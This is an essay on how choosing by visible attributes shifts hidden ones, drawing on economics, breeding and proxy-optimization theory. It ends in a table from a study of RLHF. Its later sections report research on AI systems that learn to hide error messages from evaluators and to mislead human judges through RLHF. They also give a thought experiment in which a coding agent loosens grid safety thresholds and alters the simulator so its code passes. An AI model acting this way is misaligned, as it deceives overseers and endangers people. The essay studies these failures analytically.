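*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why competitors may not inform people about a hidden attribute, even when people would choose differently if they knew about it. The paper defines a shrouded attribute as one that a firm hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Many hidden attributes, such as the guessable links, are not shrouded in this sense. One of the paper's examples is printer ink, which can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In a survey it cites, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

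Fully rational buyers would assume the worst about any price that a seller leaves out, so sellers with decent prices would publish them. But sellers can keep hiding an extra cost, a practice called shrouding, if enough buyers do not think about that cost at all.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. One hotel advertises it for $80 and earns the other $20 from parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. A rival charges the full $100 up front and makes the extras free. The rival then pays for advertisements that warn travelers about the first hotel's charges for extras. A traveler who learns about these charges can avoid them by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis, at an inconvenience worth $10. The first hotel now costs her $90 in all, so she still stays there. The rival has taught her to save money without gaining her as a customer. Gabaix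 and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The example also shows that the disclosure test can miss an attribute someone cares about. The traveler cared about the price of the extras and had overlooked it, yet after learning about it she picks the same hotel and changes only what she does during the stay. Similarly, a developer who learned that her coding tool often picks unsound libraries might keep the tool and start checking the libraries herself. To find out whether an attribute mattered to someone, we have to look at both their choice and what they do afterward.

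### Why the remedy depends on the reason

If the developer missed a flaw that she cares about, telling her about it is enough. She will pick another patch once a scanner names the unsound library. If she does not care about the flaw, she will still choose the third patch after the same warning. Protecting her customers then requires changing her incentives or removing the option, for example through a fine, a contract or a rule that somebody else must approve the code.

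Those measures also depend on information. Liability, for example, can make an indifferent company care about a harm only if someone can detect the harm and trace it to its source. One comment under *Preregistration* considers making AI companies liable when a bug in AI-written code causes a disaster for the company using the code. Where people generally notice problems, this should push developers to fix them before release. Where problems are hard to notice, the commenter expects the incentive to produce mostly AI systems whose harms are too subtle for anyone to sue over.

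Mistaking one reason for the other can also do harm. A law requiring two hoses would help buyers who had overlooked the inefficiency, but it would take away the cheap, movable unit that one buyer had knowingly chosen. A clear, credible label would help the buyers who had overlooked the problem and leave him free to ignore it. So when nobody knows which reason applies, it usually makes sense to try providing information first. But a label would do little for a housemate in the next room, where the warm air comes in, if the buyer reads it and does not care.

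## What selection does to attributes it cannot act on

The developer with the web shop chose her patch because it was short, and it came with guessable links. If she started over with eight new patches, she might get a good library or another bad one. Her chances depend on how often the generator's short patches are flawed. She can select for something other than length, but she cannot change how often patches of a given kind are flawed.

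### The part of the distribution that a choice leaves alone

As before, *v* stands for everything about a proposal that influences the selector. Let *h* be a hidden attribute, such as the security of the reset links. Among all the proposals a generator might produce, *p*(*v*) is the share with a given *v*. The conditional distribution *p*(*h* | *v*) describes how common each value of *h* is among those proposals.

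Suppose the *k* proposals are independent draws from the generator. We can picture it making each one in two steps, first drawing an appearance from *p*(*v*) and then drawing the hidden attribute from *p*(*h* | *v*). Now let the generator put off the second step until the selector has chosen. She responds only to appearances, so the delay cannot affect her choice. The generator then fills in the hidden attribute of the chosen proposal exactly as it would for any other proposal that looks the same. If *q* stands for the distributions among chosen proposals, then

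*q*(*h*) = Σᵥ *p*(*h* | *v*) *q*(*v*)

Her choice has replaced *p*(*v*) with *q*(*v*), so some appearances are now more common and others rarer. It has not changed *p*(*h* | *v*).

When items are ranked by one attribute, statisticians call another attribute of those items a concomitant. Khaledi and Kochar (2000), in *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics*, give the same formula for continuous scores, with an integral in place of the sum. One use they mention is asking how individuals picked for the highest scores on one measure will do on another.

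AI proposals are often not independent. Eight patches from one model may all use the same library, so that either all of them are sound or none is. The rejected patches can also carry information. If seven avoid a library that the eighth uses, a careful developer may wonder why. In such cases the result needs a small change to account for the other patches. Selection leaves the distribution of the chosen patch's hidden attribute unchanged, given everything the selector saw, including the patches she rejected.

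A person's choice, and not only the AI's search, affects an attribute she cannot detect if that attribute is more common among the proposals she favors than among the rest. But she cannot influence the variation in *h* that remains among proposals that look the same to her. The twin test isolates this variation because the twins look identical to her. Real patches usually differ in many ways at once, and some of the visible differences may be linked to hidden ones.

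### Eight patches or a hundred

Suppose half of a generator's patches look polished, with tidy names and full comments. A security flaw the developer cannot see occurs in 50% of the polished patches and 30% of the unpolished ones. A random patch therefore has a 40% chance of containing the flaw.

The developer picks a polished patch whenever the list includes one. With eight patches, the chance that none is polished is 1 in 256, so the patch she picks is flawed about 49.9% of the time. She would do better to take the first patch without looking at the others. The table compares her with someone who can see the flaw and avoids it whenever possible.

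| Patches offered | Chance of a flaw if she prefers polish | Chance of a flaw if she can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 16% |
| 8 | 49.9% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 50% | practically 0% |

Offering her 100 patches instead of eight does not help. Nearly every list of eight already includes a polished patch, so a longer list mostly gives her more polished patches to choose among, and half of those are flawed. She could choose the shortest polished patch, but that would lower her chance of picking a flawed one only if short polished patches were flawed less often than long ones.

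However she uses polish to choose, the flaw rate will stay between 30% and 50%, because her picks are always a mix of the two kinds of patch. Someone who can see the flaw reduces the risk further with every additional independent patch.

### Two normally distributed scores

Many attributes come in degrees. Suppose each patch has a visible score *v* for how clear it looks and a hidden score *h* for how secure it is, with higher scores being better. Both are normally distributed across the generator's patches, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. If the two scores are jointly normal, we can write the hidden score as

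*h* = *ρv* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *z*

where *z* is normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, and is independent of *v*. It represents everything about a patch's security that its appearance gives no clue to.

The developer picks the clearest-looking of eight patches. On average, the highest of eight such scores is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Since *z* played no part in her choice, its average among the chosen patches is still 0. The expected hidden score of the chosen patch is therefore 1.42 times the correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5, her preference for clear code makes her patches on average 0.71 standard deviations more secure than patches taken at random. If *ρ* is 0, it does not change their average security, and if *ρ* is −0.5, it makes them on average 0.71 standard deviations less secure.

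Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the same result for AI systems that write many answers and keep the one that an imperfect automatic checker scores highest. In their simulations, the average true quality of the chosen answer was within 0.011 standard deviations of the prediction.

With a correlation of 0.5, a longer list does help, but slowly. The best visible score among 100 patches averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in security is about 1.25. Someone who could see security directly would gain 1.42 from eight patches, and the developer would need about 270 to do as well. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a shortcut for this calculation, which raises the number of proposals to the power 1/*ρ*². Here it gives 4,096, which is far too many, because the shortcut is accurate only for very long lists. In their tests with 4, 8 and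 16 candidates, it overstated the number needed by a factor of 8 to 24.

If the correlation is −0.5, a longer list increases the expected loss, which is also about 1.25 with 100 patches. The direction of this effect does not depend on the scores being normally distributed. Khaledi and Kochar prove that if the average of one measure falls as a second measure rises, individuals who rank higher on the second do worse on the first, on average.

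Even when selection raises security on average, it can pick a patch that is less secure than the generator's average. With a correlation of 0.5 and eight patches to choose from, this happens about 22% of the time.

The shift can be much larger or smaller when the scores are not normally distributed. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a checker on short computer programs whose quality they could measure by running them. The checker's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, but when it chose from 4,096 candidates, its picks reached only 32% of the quality of a perfect checker's picks. Language models that judged Python code without running it had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet with 32 candidates they reached 74% of a perfect checker's result. That percentage measures the quality of the picks, not their improvement over a random pick, so it looks favorable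 if most candidates are already good. Still, the correlation across all candidates may not predict well how good the top-ranked ones are, and those are the ones selected.

### Selection *of* an attribute and selection *for* it

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to explain a related distinction, between selection *for* and selection *of* (passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the lowest level. Balls of the same size have the same color, and the smallest are black. The toy selects *for* small balls, because their size lets them through. There is selection *of* both small balls and black balls, because both descriptions fit the balls at the bottom.

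*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait in evolution. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason.

The developer who always takes a polished patch selects for polish. This results in selection of the flaws linked to polish, although she never selects for them. So people can select only for attributes they can detect, but there can be selection of any attribute linked to those.

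The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the distinction could apply in nature. He asked what makes it true that evolution selected for one trait and not another when the two always occur together. Nature has no mind that could intend one of them, and he thought there were no general laws about which traits are better to have. Sober answered that causes make it true. Fodor had conceded that the toy's mechanism makes it true that the toy does not sort by color, and Sober saw no reason why mechanisms in nature could not do the same.

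The same answer applies to a human selector. The developer would have picked the same polished patch if it had been sound, so she was not selecting for the flaw. This would be true even if every polished patch were flawed and every unpolished one were sound.

Selection also does not explain how a chosen item came to be the way it is. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) retells Sober's example of a school class that admits only children who read at a third-grade level. The admission rule explains why every child in the class reads that well, but not how one of them, Sam, learned to read, which had to do with his father's help. Similarly, the developer's taste explains why the shop runs on polished code, but to learn why a particular patch uses an unsound library, we would have to look at how the generator wrote it.

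Luque objects that selection is not always a filter. He imagines ten birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests its food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every bird survives and has young, so nothing is filtered out, but that pair's genes become more common. When a developer makes a single choice from a list of patches, her selection does work like a filter, since the chosen patch comes out unchanged. But if she asks for eight variations on that patch, picks one of those and asks again, her choices start to influence what the generator produces, which is closer to breeding.

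### What breeding for one trait does to others

Biologists have a well-developed theory of such side effects. Much of it goes back to a 1983 paper by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, which, according to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, set off a "cottage industry" of field studies. The biologist Kent Holsinger derives the main results in his lecture notes. Let *w* be an individual's relative fitness, meaning its chance of survival divided by the average chance. As Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, shows, selection shifts the mean of any trait *z* by

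*s* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

which is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. The formula also works for the patches if *w* is a patch's chance of being picked, relative to the average patch. When the developer has a long list and always takes a polished patch, *w* is about 2 for polished patches and 0 for the others. The covariance of *w* with the flaw is then 0.10, which is the rise from 40% to 50%.

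Lande and Arnold's method also separates direct effects from indirect ones. Let *βⱼ* be the effect of trait *j* on relative fitness when the other measured traits stay the same, and let *Pᵢⱼ* be the covariance between traits *i* and *j*. The shift in trait *i* is

*sᵢ* = *β*₁*Pᵢ*₁ + *β*₂*Pᵢ*₂ + … + *βₙPᵢₙ*

Holsinger illustrates this with 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them still alive. A larger thorax (the middle part of the body) helped a bug survive, with a direct effect of 0.58 standard deviations, while larger wings made survival less likely, with a direct effect of −0.74. Bugs with a large thorax tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), so the wings contributed −0.74 × 0.71, or about −0.53, to the shift in thorax size, which cancelled most of the thorax's direct effect. Two other body measurements contributed a further −0.12. The survivors'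 average thorax was 0.06 standard deviations smaller than the average before the storm, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

A hidden attribute has no direct effect on the selector's choice, so its *β* is zero. Selection can shift it only through its covariance with attributes she can see.

In breeding, some of this shift passes to the next generation. Breeders call the change in an unselected trait a correlated response. If *H*₁ is the heritability of the selected trait (the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences) and *H*₂ is that of the other trait, the expected response is

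*CR* = *i* √(*H*₁*H*₂) *r* *σ*₂

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, or how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average, *r* is the genetic correlation between the two traits, and *σ*₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. If both heritabilities were 1 and breeders kept the best of every eight animals, this would be the same calculation as for the eight patches. Two traits can be genetically correlated because one gene affects both, or because the genes for each are close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together.

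*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives examples from over 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. Chickens bred for high body weight laid more eggs than chickens bred for low weight, but 17.1% of their eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% for the low-weight chickens. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys bred for weight died, compared with 1.6% of turkeys from an unselected line. When male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating, breeders switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight.

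Some comparisons are harder to interpret. By six weeks of age, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain of meat chickens had died, compared with 2.2% of a line kept unselected since 1957. The two came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The evidence on dairy cows is mixed. In one experiment with only 20 cows, those bred for milk took 217 days after calving to conceive again, while ordinary cows took 74. A comparison of 625 cows found no significant difference in how this interval changed over the years.

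Not every correlated response was harmful. Faster-growing chickens also turned feed into meat more efficiently, and faster-growing pigs tended to be heavier at birth. When a side effect is harmful, the animal's limited resources may be the reason. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare* quotes Rauw and colleagues' conclusion that animals bred for high production have fewer resources left for other demands, such as coping with stress.

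Farmers could see many of these problems, so the traits were not necessarily hidden. An unselected trait changes in the same way whether breeders fail to notice it or notice it and do nothing. Once they act on it, they can select for change in the opposite direction. According to the Dutch agricultural site Groen Kennisnet, reduced fertility in dairy cows became apparent around 2000, and breeders have since paid much more attention to health and reproduction.

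Breeding over generations can have a much larger effect than a single choice, because each round changes the animals available for the next. Training AI models on people's choices is more like breeding than like a single choice. It can make the correlation between visible and hidden quality negative by rewarding code that looks polished, whether or not it is sound.

### Inferring a hidden attribute from visible ones

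A developer who knows that polished patches are flawed more often can take an unpolished one. With eight patches to choose from, her flaw rate then falls from about 50% to about 30%. In the example with normal scores, a correlation of −0.5 is as useful to her as one of 0.5, provided she knows about it. If she picks the patch that looks *least* clear, she can expect a gain in security of 0.71 standard deviations, though the code will be hard to read.

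She is still not selecting for security, and about 30% of the patches she now installs are flawed.

We can measure how much is out of her reach by splitting the variance of the hidden attribute into two parts:

Var(*h*) = Var(E[*h* | *v*]) + E[Var(*h* | *v*)]

The first part comes from differences between the averages for each appearance, which she can exploit if she knows those averages. The rest, the residual, is variance among proposals that look alike. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, the residual is 75% of the total. In the example with polished patches, it is about 96%, despite the gap between 50% and 30%. She can shrink the residual by noticing more about each patch, but not by reasoning better about what she has already noticed.

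She also needs to find out that the correlation exists, perhaps by having a security expert audit some old patches. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the expert would have to audit about 93 polished and 93 unpolished patches. The audit would still miss any kind of flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

Learning the true flaw rates is useful to a selector only if it changes how she ranks the proposals. Reddy M and Karmakar adjusted a language-model judge's scores to fit how code had performed in tests. This reduced the scores' average error by about 30%, but it never moved a lower-scoring candidate above a higher-scoring one, so it could not improve the judge's choices. Similarly, a developer who learns that half of all polished patches are flawed will have more accurate expectations, but she will still accept the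 same code if she assumes the other patches are worse.

The correlation may also change after she has learned it. Rauw and colleagues note that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and can differ between populations. They also cite a review of dairy cows in which data from before 1970 showed little or no link between milk yield and fertility. After 1975, as yields rose, researchers more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. A breeder who checked in 1965 could reasonably have concluded that selecting for milk would not harm fertility. The developer faces a similar risk whenever she switches AI models or a company updates the one she uses, because the new model's flawed code may look different.

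She could keep the estimate current by having the expert audit a sample of patches from every new model. If the expert were fast and cheap enough to check each patch before she chose, she would not need the correlation, because the flaw would be visible. Inference from appearances is most useful when it is practical to check some proposals but not all of them.

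## Why optimizing visible attributes can worsen hidden ones

Unlike the developer, whoever trains the generator can change how often polished patches are flawed. If the company behind the generator records which patches developers accept and trains it to produce more patches like those, each round of training may also change attributes that no developer can see, as in breeding.

Training on developers' choices can improve security, worsen it, or leave it unchanged, depending on how security affects the attributes that developers notice. Suppose the generator can build its reset links with a sound library or an unsound one. If both take the same effort and look equally good, training doesn't favor either, and the generator keeps whatever habit it already had. If the sound library also makes pages load faster, developers will accept more of the patches that use it, so training happens to improve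 security. If the sound library needs twenty extra lines of code and developers like short patches, they will accept fewer of the patches that use it, so training worsens security.

The objective, the score that training pushes the generator to raise, could be the same in all three cases. It might measure speed and brevity but not security. Someone who read it would also need to know how the two libraries differ to tell whether it would make the shop's code safer or more dangerous.

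### Attributes that compete for the same resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a world in which every attribute uses resources that could go to another. A person cares about *L* attributes, and a state of the world *s* gives each of them a value. The person's utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and increases with each attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and increases with each attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *b*ᵢ.

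An AI system, which the paper calls a robot, changes the world step by step to raise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for *U*. The proxy counts only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each one it counts. The only assumptions about the robot's route are that every state along the way is possible and that the proxy eventually gets as high as it can.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at some state *s*\*, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor there.

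To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute *k* is still above its floor at *s*\*. Lowering *k* slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on *k*, but it reduces *C*, which frees some resources. Since *C* is continuous, we can then raise a counted attribute a little without breaking the limit. That raises the proxy, so *s*\* did not have the highest possible proxy score, and the robot cannot have settled there.

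The proof assumes that *C* rises with every attribute, so lowering any one of them always frees resources for the others. It does not require the robot to want *k* to be low. A well-built library violates the assumption if using it takes no extra effort or makes pages faster. The theorem therefore covers hidden attributes that take resources to provide, such as the security of a link, which a generator must spend time checking to see whether anyone can guess it.

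The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and *U* is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality.

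Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. If the proxy counts all four attributes equally, each ends at 5, because 4 × 5² = 100. If it counts only two, those two end at √50, or about 7.1, and the other two end at zero.

| Attributes the proxy counts | Final value of each | Final value of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

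The harm may take a while to appear. Suppose the website starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1. Designers who checked while the total was rising would conclude that the proxy was working.

### How bad the loss can get

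With a floor of zero, the total in this example can never be terrible. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, if we ignore the floors, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set for every level *u*. Here, a compact set is one that contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, the condition means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.

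Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For any proxy, any attribute *k* that it omits, and any utility level *u*, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below if the floor of *k* is low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example that shows the role of the floor. In it, we care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. With a floor of zero, optimizing the proxy raises happiness to 4.25 and lowers beauty to 0. If we lower the floor to −10, happiness rises by another 0.07 and beauty falls by 10. The total drops to −5.7, but the proxy score still rises because it leaves out beauty.

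Leaving an attribute at its floor is sometimes the right choice. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Each unit of *x* that the robot gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility.

Neth thinks the compactness condition doesn't correctly identify when optimizing a proxy does harm. The condition can hold when there is no harm. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and neither can fall below zero, optimizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The condition can also fail when there is harm, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

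He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 implies that, under this condition, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than when we started. The condition seems to fit a web shop whose security is currently decent, since no amount of tidy code would make up for links that anyone can guess.

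The damage would not occur if the robot left every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this too, but they admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes. They also consider letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that counts whatever matters most at that moment. Neth answers that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't measure them all.

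### Workers and companies judged on part of the job

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. Standard theory predicted that employers would pay bonuses for good results, but many pay fixed wages. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that this is because most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws workers' attention away from the rest.

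"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to drill the basic skills on the test. In the paper's formal model, a worker divides effort among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total, so increasing the reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be, and sometimes the best contract has no such reward.

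Their factory example shows how fixing one problem can cause another. Workers paid per item may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer starts monitoring quality, the workers may wear out the machines instead. Similarly, if a company adds a security scan to its generator's training, the generator's code may get worse in some other way, such as becoming harder to maintain.

A fixed wage makes sense only if people do a fair amount of unmeasured work without extra pay, as many teachers do. How a generator behaves without rewards depends on its earlier training. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Two generators could not divide a patch's brevity and security this way, because the same lines of code determine both.

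Paul Christiano has imagined a company that makes every decision by A/B test, showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping the one that scores better. He thought it "would burn every resource it couldn't measure". Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would use up its customers' goodwill, make no progress in research, and get into trouble with regulators. This is a thought experiment, not evidence about real companies, whose managers can notice deteriorating code and overrule a test. But it shows how a long series of choices can cause this damage even when each one looked sensible.

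### Training on the judgments of people who see only part

In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. She raised the scores without teaching the skill they were supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the case in a footnote, but it differs from their main examples, which involve shifting effort from an unmeasured skill to a measured one.

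*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an AI system for doing something similar. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns from the comparisons to predict what people prefer, and further training pushes the AI system toward outputs with high predicted scores. Earlier theory assumed that these people saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues suppose that they see only part of it, such as a log file, and guess the rest.

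Let *J* be the true average value of what a system does and *J*ₒ its average value in the eyes of the evaluators. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which they overrate it, counting zero whenever they don't, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

*J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Training raises *J*ₒ, which measures how good the AI's behavior looks to the evaluators. Suppose it produces behavior that looks better than the truly best behavior but is worse. Compared with the best behavior, this behavior has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* (its true quality), so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, the difference between *J*ₒ and *J*, is higher. The evaluators therefore overestimate this behavior more than the best behavior (higher *E*⁺), underestimate it less (lower *E*⁻), or both.

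If *E*⁺ has gone up, Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, because the system looks better partly by making evaluators overrate it more. If *E*⁻ has gone down, they call it overjustification, because the system does worse work to keep evaluators from underrating it. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what evaluators see depends only on what happened, without random noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that the evaluation error must also shift in the worse behavior's favor by at least as much as true value falls.

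Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an AI agent that installs software while a person reads the log. In the first example, the agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log does not mention one of the programs, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A person who thinks the agent probably skipped it will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide errors.

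In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which the person would rather not read. But if the person suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation, they will prefer the long one, so the agent learns to produce it.

Trusting evaluators reward hidden errors, and making them more suspicious does not solve the problem because they then reward needless explanation. Evaluators who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the agent behaved in each way would be right on average even if they saw nothing. The paper calls this unrealistic, since training keeps changing what the agent does and the evaluators' beliefs may not keep up.

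Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive, because its definition refers only to the size of the errors and how good the behavior looks. A generator could learn to write code that catches every error and continues silently, because such patches looked more reliable to the developers choosing between them.

If designers know what evaluators will believe after seeing each log, they can account for those beliefs in training. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behavior. Training that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the evaluators' comparisons could reveal only an average value for the two, no matter how many they made. The twin patches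 also look the same, so better statistics cannot help distinguish them either.

### Proxies that respond to every attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies completely ignore some of what people care about. A real proxy might respond to every attribute but be simpler than human values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this objection to Neth, though his own version is milder. He describes someone who values α*x* + β*y* but does not know the weights, and so uses *x* + *y* as a proxy. He calls it a limitation that the model leaves out such proxies, but he still considers proxies that omit attributes worth studying, because some things are hard to measure.

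A proxy of this simpler kind can work well. Suppose true value is 2*x* + *y* and the squares of *x* and *y* can add up to at most 100. The highest possible true value is 22.4. Maximizing *x* + *y* instead gives a true value of 21.2, a loss of about 5%, and neither attribute falls to its minimum.

Cross and colleagues reply that optimizing a proxy that responds to every attribute can still lead to disaster. They define a tradeoff proxy as one that rises with every attribute people value but may weigh those attributes differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that if the possible states are bounded, optimizing some tradeoff proxy leads to a state worth η or less exactly when the frontier contains such a state.

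In the website example, the worst states on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the others at zero, for a total of 10. So a proxy that responds to all four attributes can do worse than the one that leaves two out, which ended at 14.1. The weights don't have to be very extreme for this to happen. A proxy that adds up all four attributes but multiplies ad revenue by ten ends at about 12.8.

We should also expect uneven weights when evaluators perceive some attributes only faintly. Suppose they value all four attributes equally but perceive changes in diversity and well-being as a tenth of their real size. A proxy that learns from their choices will then give those two a tenth of the weight it gives the others, and the total ends at 15.5, not much better than if the evaluators had not noticed them at all. If they perceive the changes as half their real size, the total is 19.0, so in this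 example at least, a rough impression of an attribute is enough to prevent most of the harm.

The objection is less reassuring when an attribute is completely hidden. A proxy that learns only from people's choices can respond to such an attribute only through visible attributes linked to it, and Neth warns that these links may disappear under optimization.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some weightings of the two lead it to give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They also show that agreeing with people about most states helps little. A system that controls two railway switches can set them in four combinations, one of which makes two trains crash. Its objective might rate the three safe combinations exactly as people do and still rate the crash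 highest.

These results prove that disastrous proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that estimating the likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. They also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has a shape they call "not terribly natural".

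### How much optimization the results require

The theorems about proxies describe the end state of optimization, not how quickly the process reaches it. Theorem 1 concerns the state in which the process settles, and Cross and colleagues let the optimizer's power grow without limit. Neth notes that we cannot say when the harm will begin without further assumptions about the path optimization takes. In the website example, the first half of the optimization was an improvement.

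A developer who picks one of eight patches does very little optimizing. The generator would have written the patch she picks anyway, and if nobody has trained it on such picks, there is no particular reason to think that its clearest patches gained their clarity at the expense of security.

Training on many choices, such as the five million votes behind Arena's image generators, can optimize visible attributes much more strongly than a single choice can. How much this has changed hidden attributes in practice would have to be measured, though Neth cites one experiment in which true quality rose and then fell as training raised a learned score.

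A generator can also optimize for the developer's approval within a single task. If it predicts how much she will like a patch and tries thousands of versions to raise that prediction, the patch she sees has already been strongly selected for her approval, even if she only says yes or no to it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from a highly capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. This is one argument for milder optimization.

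In one thought experiment, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it made random changes, it would probably never get one accepted. A very capable agent that aims for few outages and good simulation results might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could loosen the thresholds and then alter the simulator so that the code still passed. The utility would record fewer outages while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew.

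## What trained models put into the attributes people do not check

Suppose an expert audits the web shop and finds the guessable links. There are three possible explanations. The generator may have learned to write such links from its training data, if much of the public code in it builds links the same way. The reward may have caused the flaw, if training favored short patches that pass tests and so made the unsound library more common. Or the generator may have been unable to write anything better.

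These three explanations predict different things. A flaw inherited from the data should be present before any reward training and should change when the data change. A flaw that comes from the reward should become more common as reward training continues, and less common under a reward that penalizes it. If the capability is missing, the generator will fail even when someone asks it to avoid that specific flaw. More than one explanation can be true, and few experiments test all three.

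### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects correctness. The study used two language models that were small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles.

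For the questions, they tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten programming students had ten minutes per program.

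| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
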